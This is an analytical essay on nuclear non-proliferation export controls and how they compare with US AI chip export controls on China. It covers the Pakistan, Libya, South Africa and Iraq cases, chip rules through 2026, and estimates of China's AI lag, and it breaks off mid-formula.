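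The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led the United States to set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program, because aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan. On 8 January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would do so "for the time being", as Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* (2018) reports from the American records. In 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment from Congress and agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. Congress insisted that aid to Pakistan would stop if it tested a weapon.

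The State Department argued in an April 1981 paper that insecurity drives countries to seek nuclear weapons, so a closer military relationship might persuade Pakistan that it did not need the bomb. The department's own intelligence analysts had written a month earlier that "Pakistan will not give up this program." In practice, the American aim narrowed from stopping enrichment to preventing a test.

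| Year | What American officials believed | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad | sent an envoy to warn General Zia, and supplied F-16 fighters with an advanced radar warning receiver |
| 1984 | Pakistan might soon be able to stockpile weapons | asked Zia not to enrich uranium above 5 percent |
| 1986 | Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one device | certified that Pakistan did not possess a device |
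| 1987 | Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90 percent | certified again |
| 1990 | Soviet troops had left Afghanistan | refused to certify, and ended most aid |

The argument within the U.S. government over Pakistan's program was sharpest in 1984. In August, a State Department report described a "stark choice" between accepting the program, which would probably lead Congress to end aid anyway, and ending the security relationship, which would endanger the Afghan resistance. The report called either outcome a serious defeat. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) shows how officials tried to avoid choosing. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the president to threaten to cut aid if Pakistan enriched uranium above 5 percent. Reagan asked for the limit in a September letter to Zia but left out the explicit threat. Zia's reply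 did not mention 5 percent.

The limit would have been weak even if Zia had kept to it, because most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is already done at 5 percent. A plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year from natural uranium would need only about three and a half months to make the same amount from a stock of 5-percent uranium.

In 1985 Congress passed two more laws. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The Solarz amendment required an end to aid if a government or its agents illegally tried to buy bomb-related goods in the United States. Two years later, customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges and beryllium, a metal that can be used to trigger a bomb. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration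 Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the dispute that followed. Adelman wanted to stop the aid. The State Department feared that ending it would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow about Afghanistan.

Reagan kept aid to Pakistan going. Congress let the Symington waiver lapse that autumn, which briefly held up new money, and then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan wanted. In a January 1988 statement, the White House argued that disrupting the relationship would harm American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to achieve what the sponsors of the laws wanted (Reagan Library, 1988). A further $4 billion was due for 1988 to 1993, half of it for military purchases, according to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988).

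Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, calls the 1990 sanctions too little, too late, since he dates Pakistan's basic nuclear capability to 1987. He also thinks they did harm, because Pakistanis felt that Washington had indulged the program while it needed Pakistan and punished it afterwards. In his account, they then lost respect for the rules, and A.Q. Khan's network flourished. That resentment can't have started the network, which had already sold centrifuge technology to Iran in 1987.

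Scholars disagree about the policy as a whole. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that the United States tried to stop Pakistan's weapons program and, when that failed, worked to prevent testing and the building of usable weapons. Cavanna uses newly declassified archives to argue that American leaders put non-proliferation second whenever it conflicted with other goals in India and Pakistan, and inadvertently encouraged the spread of weapons there. These accounts are compatible for the 1980s, when Washington set a limit that didn't threaten the supply line to Afghanistan. Pakistan did not test until 1998. The threat to its aid may have helped prevent a test during the 1980s, but it explains much less about the eight years after the aid ended.

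American arms did not remove Pakistan's motive either. Perkovich thinks hardly anything could have, because Pakistani leaders saw the bomb as the only way to equal India. The political scientist Andrew Coe suggests instead that Pakistan expected the arms whether or not it gave up the bomb. Pakistan got both the arms and the bomb in the 1980s, which supports Coe on this point.

### Libya trades its program away

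Libya was under pressure over terrorism long before anyone pressed it about nuclear weapons. The UN imposed the 1992 embargo partly to make Libya hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. When Libya surrendered them in April 1999, the Security Council suspended the embargo, but the separate American sanctions remained.

In secret talks that year, Libyan envoys offered to give up their chemical weapons. The Clinton administration put the offer aside because it wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. Miller (2019) suggests that in such bargains governments should consider putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes, and should provide sanctions relief promptly. The order may have mattered in Libya, because Khan's network delivered the weapon drawings and most of the centrifuge parts after 1999. But nobody knows whether the Libyans would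 have given up their nuclear program as well as their chemical weapons.

Libyan officials approached British intelligence about their weapons in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The talks moved slowly until October, when the seizure of centrifuge parts from the ship BBC China made it pointless to deny the enrichment program. Within weeks, Libya let British and American experts visit its weapons sites. After Libya renounced the program in December, the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004.

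American officials gave the Iraq war much of the credit for Libya's nuclear offer. Critics pointed to Libya's earlier offer in 1999 and its need for foreign investment in its oil industry. The dates fit both explanations, since Libya had wanted sanctions lifted for years but made its nuclear offer only when American troops were gathering in the Gulf. Supplier controls contributed less, since they had hardly delayed Libya's program, but monitoring the illicit trade gave negotiators evidence that Libya could not explain away.

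Libya's bargain also affected later ones. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons.

### South Africa loses its reason for a bomb

South Africa's main military worry eased in December 1988, about nine years after it built its first bomb, when it signed an agreement with Angola and Cuba. The agreement required Cuban troops to leave Angola and provided for the independence of Namibia, which South Africa controlled. American diplomats had worked towards that settlement for most of the decade. F.W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the bombs destroyed in February 1990. When he revealed the program in 1993, he named the Cuban withdrawal and the end of the Cold War among his reasons, and said the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. South Africa joined the NPT in July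 1991.

Some observers suspect that de Klerk's white government also did not want its successors to inherit a nuclear arsenal. He gave the written order fifteen days after releasing Nelson Mandela from prison, and his stated reasons don't rule out this motive. Either way, the decision came from a change in South Africa's enemies or its rulers.

Supplier controls contributed little to South Africa's disarmament. The settlement in southern Africa did more to remove a motive for nuclear weapons than any other measure in the four countries, and its main purpose was to end a regional war. Disarmament also didn't depend on delaying South Africa's first bomb, which already existed. A much larger arsenal might have been harder to give up, but the government had limited itself to seven weapons anyway.

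### Iraq and the time that nobody could measure

Even without supplier controls, Iraq would probably not have enriched enough uranium for a bomb before 1993, so the 1991 war would have come first. A delay of months mattered only for Iraq's crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel, and the 1990 embargo hindered that program.

After the war, inspectors and sanctions stopped the program, but outsiders could not see this clearly once the inspectors left in 1998. Intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's work before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. In October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its program. They thought Iraq could have a bomb within a year if it got fissile material from abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think there was good evidence of a revived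 program.

President George W. Bush used the shorter estimate in a speech that month. That estimate applied only if Iraq bought or stole bomb material, which suppliers and inspectors had prevented for more than a decade. Even with the agencies' mistaken view of the program, the longer estimate left at least four years for inspections to continue.

Supplier controls also produced some of the evidence that analysts misread. In 2001, authorities in Jordan stopped a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes on its way to Iraq. Tubes of that size and strength were on the dual-use list because they can serve as centrifuge rotors. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for that purpose, while centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

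UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The invading governments had other reasons for the war, including Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons, but the nuclear warning was among the most frightening. Sanctions and inspections had given these governments more time than they realized.

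### Fourteen years to repair the lists

Governments could also use the time to improve the rules. Suppliers dealt with the largest and most visible sales fairly quickly. In his reply to reviewers of his book, in a forum with contributions by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists seven countries that got enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980: Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. He finds no clear case of a European state transferring such technology after 1980. Transfers through private firms continued, however, including German engineers' help to Iraq.

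Controls on smaller goods took much longer. In 1978 Britain discovered that inverters were on no control list and, according to the National Security Archive, wanted the suppliers to draw up a list of such dual-use items. The NSG did not adopt one until 1992. Also from 1978, American law required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, but the NSG did not make this a general condition of sale until 1992.

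In the meantime, Washington had to ask governments to act one case at a time:

- In 1984, six years after the British discovery, American officials were still trying to find out whether Turkey meant to control inverters.
- In 1985 they asked West Germany about aluminium tubes for Khan's laboratory, and the government told German firms that they would need a licence.
- In 1987, when Pervez tried to buy steel, international controls covered finished centrifuge tubes but not raw bars of the same metal. An American exporter needed a licence for the bars only if it had reason to know that they were for enrichment.

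The fourteen-year gap was far longer than any delay the controls had achieved. Williamson estimates that American demarches set back Pakistan's enrichment by about two years. Pakistan had enough uranium for a bomb by 1986 at the latest, six years before the dual-use list existed. Iraq began and lost its enrichment program during the gap. Suppliers did not want to lose sales, the group had stopped meeting, and its members agreed on the dual-use list only after Iraq had embarrassed them. They added the catch-all rule in 2004, after the exposure of Khan's network embarrassed them again.

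Inspection rules improved for the same reason. Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the sites and materials that governments declared. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to undeclared sites and the right to take environmental samples there. Traces of enriched uranium can reveal what a building was used for even after its equipment is gone. About 140 states now apply the protocol.

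The NPT grew from just under 100 members in the mid-1970s to about 190. France and China joined in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. If more states had built bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, their neighbours might have been less willing to join. Supplier controls contributed to the growth in membership, but their effect can't be separated from that of security guarantees and American pressure in the same years.

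### Whether delay needs a measure on motive

Many critics of supplier controls argue that delay is useful only if someone also changes the buyer's reasons for wanting a bomb, since a determined government eventually finds a substitute for what it was refused. South Korea's case supports this argument, because it gave up its weapons program when Washington both blocked a sale and threatened its reactor loans.

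In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a weapons program already under way. The sanctions succeeded in three. He notes that the count leaves out governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. By his account, the threat works only if it is credible and the country depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Laws that Congress passed in the mid-1970s made the threat credible. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programs before then and did not expect the punishment, which helps explain why they backed down when it came.

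Miller doubts that supplier controls achieve much without sanctions to enforce them. He notes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several others have. Supplier controls can't easily explain this, because Japan, the Soviet Union and the main European sellers all belonged to the NSG. This is a good argument, but American protection also gives allies less need for a bomb. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops stationed in a country, and those troops also defend it.

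Matthew Fuhrmann, one of Miller's reviewers, suspects that Miller's statistical results may partly reflect the NPT, which entered into force only a few years before the American laws. Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programs between 1970 and 1976. Another reviewer, the historian Jayita Sarkar, points to the exceptions Washington made, including one for Pakistan, and argues that the sanctions laws mainly pacified Congress and "in reality did little". Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but thinks that American policy still changed greatly after 1964.

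In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics looks at what states with weapons programs did in the year after each foreign policy measure. She counts closing or reducing enrichment or reprocessing plants as rollback, and adding to them as proliferation.

| | Rolled back | Proliferated | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear sanctions | 9.1% | 14.4% | 668 |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6.3% | 16.4% | 208 |

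Petrovics concludes that sanctions are counterproductive and that lasting cooperation works better. States with civil nuclear cooperation agreements rolled back their weapons programs in more than 12 percent of years, compared with 5 percent for states without them.

The figures are weak evidence that sanctions made rollback less likely. There were 13 rollbacks in 208 years with sanctions and 61 in 668 years without, a difference that could be due to chance. Miller explains the poor results by noting that governments impose sanctions on the programs that are hardest to stop. The cooperation figures have the opposite bias, because a government already losing interest in a bomb is more likely to sign a cooperation agreement.

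Supplier controls and sanctions may also reinforce each other. Suppose foreign intelligence has a 10 percent chance each year of discovering a secret program. If a supplier's refusal to sell lengthens the program from seven years to ten, the chance of discovery before it finishes rises from 52 to 65 percent. A government that fears sanctions then has more reason not to start, even though the controls alone would not have stopped it.

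### The value of waiting without a plan

Delay could be worth having even if no government plans how to use the time, because leaders die or lose office and enemies make peace. A two-year delay also means two more years in which nobody can use the bomb. Argentina and Brazil are the best examples. Supplier refusals had probably helped to slow their nuclear programs. Both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

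Hymans's list of bomb projects allows a rough estimate of what waiting is worth. The ten projects begun since 1970 add up to 159 years of work, and six of them ended without a bomb. The chance of a project ending in any one year was therefore about 4 percent:

6 / 159 ≈ 0.038

At that rate, a two-year delay gives about a 7 percent chance that the program ends before it succeeds. But outside action contributed to many of the endings. War stopped Iraq's program, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and foreign pressure played a large part in ending South Korea's and Libya's programs. Only Yugoslavia and Brazil came close to stopping on their own. If only those two are counted, the chance falls to about 1.3 percent a year, or 2.5 percent for a two-year delay.

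There are too few cases to offer more than a guide, but they suggest that a short delay has some value even without a plan, and that outside action could triple that value. A delay of ten or fifteen years would matter more. Even at 1.3 percent a year, a program has a 17 percent chance of ending by itself within fifteen years.

Political changes can also work against the governments that gained the time. The campaign against Pakistan's purchases began in November 1978. Thirteen months later, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan gave Washington a reason to protect Pakistan, so most of the delay the campaign caused came when the United States was least willing to use it.

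## How AI chip controls compare with nuclear supplier controls

Many governments negotiated the nuclear rules over years, while the United States began controlling AI chips on its own. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences, began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. The government has changed its policy repeatedly since, sometimes tightening it and sometimes letting sales resume.

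### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

AI developers train and run their models on chips that do huge numbers of calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. BIS defines the restricted chips mainly by speed, so Nvidia could design slower chips for China that stayed under the limit.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
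| October 2022 | required licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | extended the rules to more products and countries |
| January 2025 | issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the limits, then allowed them again three months later |
| May 2025 | announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
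| January 2026 | began considering licences for the much faster H200 |
| June 2026 | restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, then lifted the restriction |
| November 2026 | required licences for many data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies |

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 rules were meant to close loopholes that let China buy or make certain high-end chips. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the 2025 H20 reversal.

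The H200 decision was the largest relaxation. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces it to President Trump's October 2025 summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review of applications. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States before export.

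Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

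Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. On 31 May 2026, BIS made clear that exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign data centres. In November, BIS announced a rule that now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (BIS, 2026).

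Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12,000,000. Total processing performance is a chip's calculations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

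Smuggling is harder to measure. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions. An Nvidia H100, the chip before the H200, needs around 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about a million chips. That is more than the 600,000 in Hong Kong, but it rests on one firm's estimate.

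In June 2026 the Trump administration extended licensing from chips to AI models when it ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend public access to its most powerful models over national security concerns. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

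Some members of Congress want to write controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to reverse. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with major arms sales.

### Whether to sell to China

Strict chip controls have support in both parties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called reports of advanced American chips reaching Chinese companies unacceptable and promised to find out who had known about it. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting national security at risk to increase Nvidia's profits, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking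 Committee* (2026). Her main argument was that China's military should not be able to use American AI technology against the United States. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines that make them.

Huang replies that refusing to sell would give Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, a protected market, while licensed sales preserve American influence (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). His argument is weakened by the case of the H200, where China was protecting Huawei's market even after Washington had approved sales. The case also suggests that Beijing will accept a shortage now to build its own industry, which is roughly what Huang warns about.

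William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who ran American export controls, thinks both supporters and opponents of strict controls are wrong. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict controls cut the revenue American companies use to develop their next products and encourage other countries to produce substitutes. He gives satellites, night-vision equipment and encryption as earlier examples. But he expects part of any large export to reach China and Russia. He thinks such leaks mattered less when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it.

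### Compute as the new uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains the best-known version of the nuclear analogy, comparing AI chips with uranium and other fissile material. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. States that secured uranium could limit who built a bomb, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could do something similar by tracking AI chips. They propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location checks into the chips.

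Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. For great powers such as China, they rely mainly on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Their analogy therefore gives little support to current US controls, most of which target China. It better fits a buyer like Libya, which had money but could not have made the parts itself.

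Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). He treats American chip controls as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the best chips only if an international agency certified its regulation of advanced AI.

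Belfield's plan would give buyers a reason to cooperate, which the present controls lack. It would offer chips in return for oversight, as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology in return for inspection. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute.

### Tencent's chips and the Soviet Union's

Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, think hardware controls are futile. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), they studied models from the Chinese company Tencent. In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that matched or beat several leading open models on some tests. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on H20 chips, which it could buy legally. They also examined the training code and found that it required modern Nvidia data-centre chips.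 Other Tencent projects used restricted chips. The paper names three ways around the controls, which are buying chips before a ban, smuggling them and renting them abroad.

The evidence shows that the limits left gaps, but not that hardware controls cannot work. Tencent trained its model on a chip that the rules allowed. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its calculating speed, which the rules restrict, is only about 15 percent of the H100's. Its large memory makes it more useful than that figure suggests. One of the restricted-chip examples, a model for generating video games, used just eight H100s, which fit in a single server.

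Cold War controls on technology for the Soviet bloc may be a closer precedent for AI chip controls on China than the nuclear cases are. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan managed them through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, from 1949 to 1994. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom.

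Export control lists tend to grow. CoCom members meant to restrict only goods of military value, but civilian and military technology overlapped, and American officials kept asking for more restrictions. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies with a "high fence" around it, but Lind and Mastanduno think the yard has already grown. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give sellers more reason to cheat.

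Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In 1987 American analysts discovered that the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Finally, enforcement caused quarrels among allies, especially when Washington tried to apply its own rules to foreign companies.

The estimated effect was still considerable. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated that the controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain was judging his own program, which weakens his estimate as it does Williamson's for Pakistan. The CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

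Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy could not absorb or spread the technology it obtained. China's economy can do both. Their argument resembles Hymans's about bomb programs, and similarly implies that the same refusal to sell should delay a capable buyer for less time than a badly run one.

### What the two kinds of control have in common

Few companies can make advanced chips, so blocking sales is easier to organise than it was for inverters. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A government trying to block Pakistan's centrifuge parts had to find dozens of small orders. Blocking an ASML machine is more like blocking the French reprocessing plant, because there is one seller and its government knows about the sale.

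American chip controls also reach further than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's because they cover chips made abroad with American technology. Washington therefore does not always need a foreign government to change its law. In 1978, it had to persuade each government separately to block goods that no list covered.

Chip factories, like nuclear programs, depend on skilled people. They need years of practice to make advanced chips with few defects, and their machines need constant maintenance. Lind and Mastanduno report that American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop staff from Tokyo Electron and ASML servicing equipment in China. Withholding engineers probably delayed Libya's nuclear program far more than withholding parts did. The same may be true of China's chip factories, though China has many more engineers who can learn the work than Libya had.

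Sellers lose money in both cases, but AI companies stand to lose far more. The inverter enquiry that alarmed Britain in 1978 was worth £2 million. Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, after Huang had lobbied for months for the policy that allowed them. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Governments that host these companies, like West Germany in 1978, have reason to doubt whether a sale is dangerous.

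Diplomacy complicates chip controls much as the Afghan war complicated policy towards Pakistan. Trump relaxed the H200 policy after meeting Xi, and the November 2026 rule came as he prepared for further talks, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). China can also bargain in ways that Pakistan could not, because American companies want to sell to its customers and America's allies fear its retaliation.

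Middlemen have operated in some of the same places in both cases. Khan's network made centrifuge parts in Malaysia, and senators now cite Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as places where Chinese developers use American chips remotely. They also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies reselling its computing power would have to verify who their users were and where. Khan's suppliers used false end-user certificates, which the authorities seldom checked. A technical check on each user would be harder to fake, but it would rely on a seller that profits from the sale.

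Renting chips resembles buying enrichment as a service. Under the Koeberg contract, for example, South Africa would have received fuel without the machines that enrich uranium. An enrichment supplier knows how far it has enriched the uranium, but a cloud company may know only how many chips a customer is using, not whether the customer is training a model for shopping or for cyberattacks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

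The most important difference is China's industry. Kroenig's study found that industrial capacity mattered even more than foreign help, and none of the nuclear buyers had industrial capacity comparable to China's. China has its own chip designers, factories, cloud companies and AI laboratories. When suppliers refuse to sell it chips, they therefore create a large, rich market for Chinese substitutes, whereas Pakistan's engineers made inverters for only one customer.

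Quantity matters too. A bomb needs about 5,000 SWU of enrichment however many bombs other countries have, and a finished plant can go on making them for decades. AI developers need more and better chips to keep up with their rivals, and chips fail with heavy use. In 2024 Belfield projected that the largest training runs could grow from 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-4, to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. That is a factor of 10,000 in about seven years:

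growth per year = 10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7

If training runs grow at the rate Belfield projected, a stock of chips that could train a leading model this year could do only 27 percent of the necessary work in the same time next year, and 7 percent the year after. A stockpile or smuggled shipment would lose its value quickly, so chip controls could work better than nuclear controls against a buyer who had stocked up in advance. But training runs may grow more slowly than that, and better algorithms offset some of the loss.

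The volume of trade also makes chip controls harder to enforce. Suppliers could stop most of Pakistan's French bellows by seizing 9,000 pieces. Chips sell in the millions, so a smuggler can divert thousands without visibly changing the total.

No treaty supports the chip rules. NPT members promised not to seek nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check the nuclear materials they declare. China has made no comparable promise about AI and sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, lets each of its 42 members decide what to sell and targets no particular country. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to its lists, as it has in the NSG. Because one government writes the chip rules, it can fix or drop them quickly. The NSG took fourteen years to add dual-use goods, whereas BIS extended its first rules within a year. BIS issued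 a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and dropped it in May.

AI development has no single milestone comparable to a country's first nuclear weapon. That weapon gives the country a new ability, and the date the country acquired it is usually known within a few years. AI models improve continuously, and different abilities arrive at different times. Controls might cause a three-month delay in a model that can find software flaws but no delay in one that translates documents. The number of copies a country can run also matters, so a Chinese model as good as the best American one would be less useful if China had too few chips to run it for everyone who needed it.

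### How far behind China is

Researchers can measure the frontier lag, the time between a capability appearing in the leading AI models and in a rival's. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests, so it doesn't depend on one benchmark, but companies can train their models to do well on popular tests. It also covers only public models, so the true lag is longer if American laboratories hold back better models for longer than Chinese laboratories do.

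China's own chip production is small compared with its needs. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. By its specifications, a 910C does about four-fifths as many calculations per second as an H200, so meeting that target would give Huawei the equivalent of about 480,000 H200s, fewer than the number waiting in Hong Kong. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that shortages of chipmaking equipment have caused severe bottlenecks in Chinese factories and left them with fewer usable chips.

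Chinese developers often say that a lack of compute is their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the American ban had left his company short of advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much compute. His team used most of its compute to meet customer demand, which left little for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

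These statements are good evidence of a shortage, since both men knew what their own teams lacked. They are weaker evidence of its size, because a developer who has fallen behind has a reason to blame chips and can also use a shortage to argue for more government support.

### Why the lag is not the delay

The lag compares China with the United States. The delay caused by controls compares China with what it would have achieved if it could have bought freely:

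delay = lag with controls − lag without controls

If Chinese models are seven months behind and would have been four months behind without the controls, the controls have delayed them by three months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the delay is zero. If they would have been three months ahead, the delay is ten months, which is longer than the lag.

Nobody has measured how far Chinese models would have lagged American ones without controls. Epoch's average lag starts in 2023, after the first rules, so it doesn't cover the period before them. Even its early part is weak evidence of the effect of a shortage, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and, until the October 2023 rules, could legally buy versions with only slight restrictions. American companies had also started building large language models earlier, with more money, and would probably have led for a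 while even if Nvidia had sold to everyone.

Other factors shorten the lag. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, so the lag may be short even if the chip shortage is severe. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

Beijing's own policy makes the delay from American controls even harder to calculate. Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 came from its government's decision to keep out H200s, which Washington had offered to let it buy. That part counts as delay from the controls only if they caused the decision. They may have, because China had good reason not to depend again on a supplier it had already lost once.

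## How falling compute requirements shorten the delay from chip controls

Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, as it did when Pakistan was buying inverters. Better machines do that work faster or with less electricity, but they don't reduce the amount of work. A good designer can use less uranium, since South Africa's bombs used 55 kilograms and an efficient one needs about 25, but nobody can repeat that saving every year. AI developers, however, find new methods every year that let a model reach the same capability with less compute, a trend called algorithmic progress. A country that is short of chips can therefore wait until the capability it wants needs no more compute than it has.

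### How long a rival has to wait

Suppose the leading developer trains a model with an amount of compute C, and a rival has only C/R. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor g each year, it will be C/g^t after t years. The rival can match the model once the need has fallen to what it has:

C / g^t = C / R

t = ln R / ln g

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) waits about 1.3 years if compute requirements fall sixfold a year, and 2.1 years if they fall threefold. A rival with a hundredth of the compute waits 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. These examples cover the range in Justin Lin's guess that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba.

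The delay from chip controls grows slowly as the gap in compute widens. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, halving a rival's compute adds less than five months to its wait, and smuggling that doubles its compute shortens the wait by the same amount. In an enrichment plant, by contrast, idling half the machines doubles the time needed for each bomb.

The rival's own compute also grows. If it grows by a factor h each year, the formula becomes:

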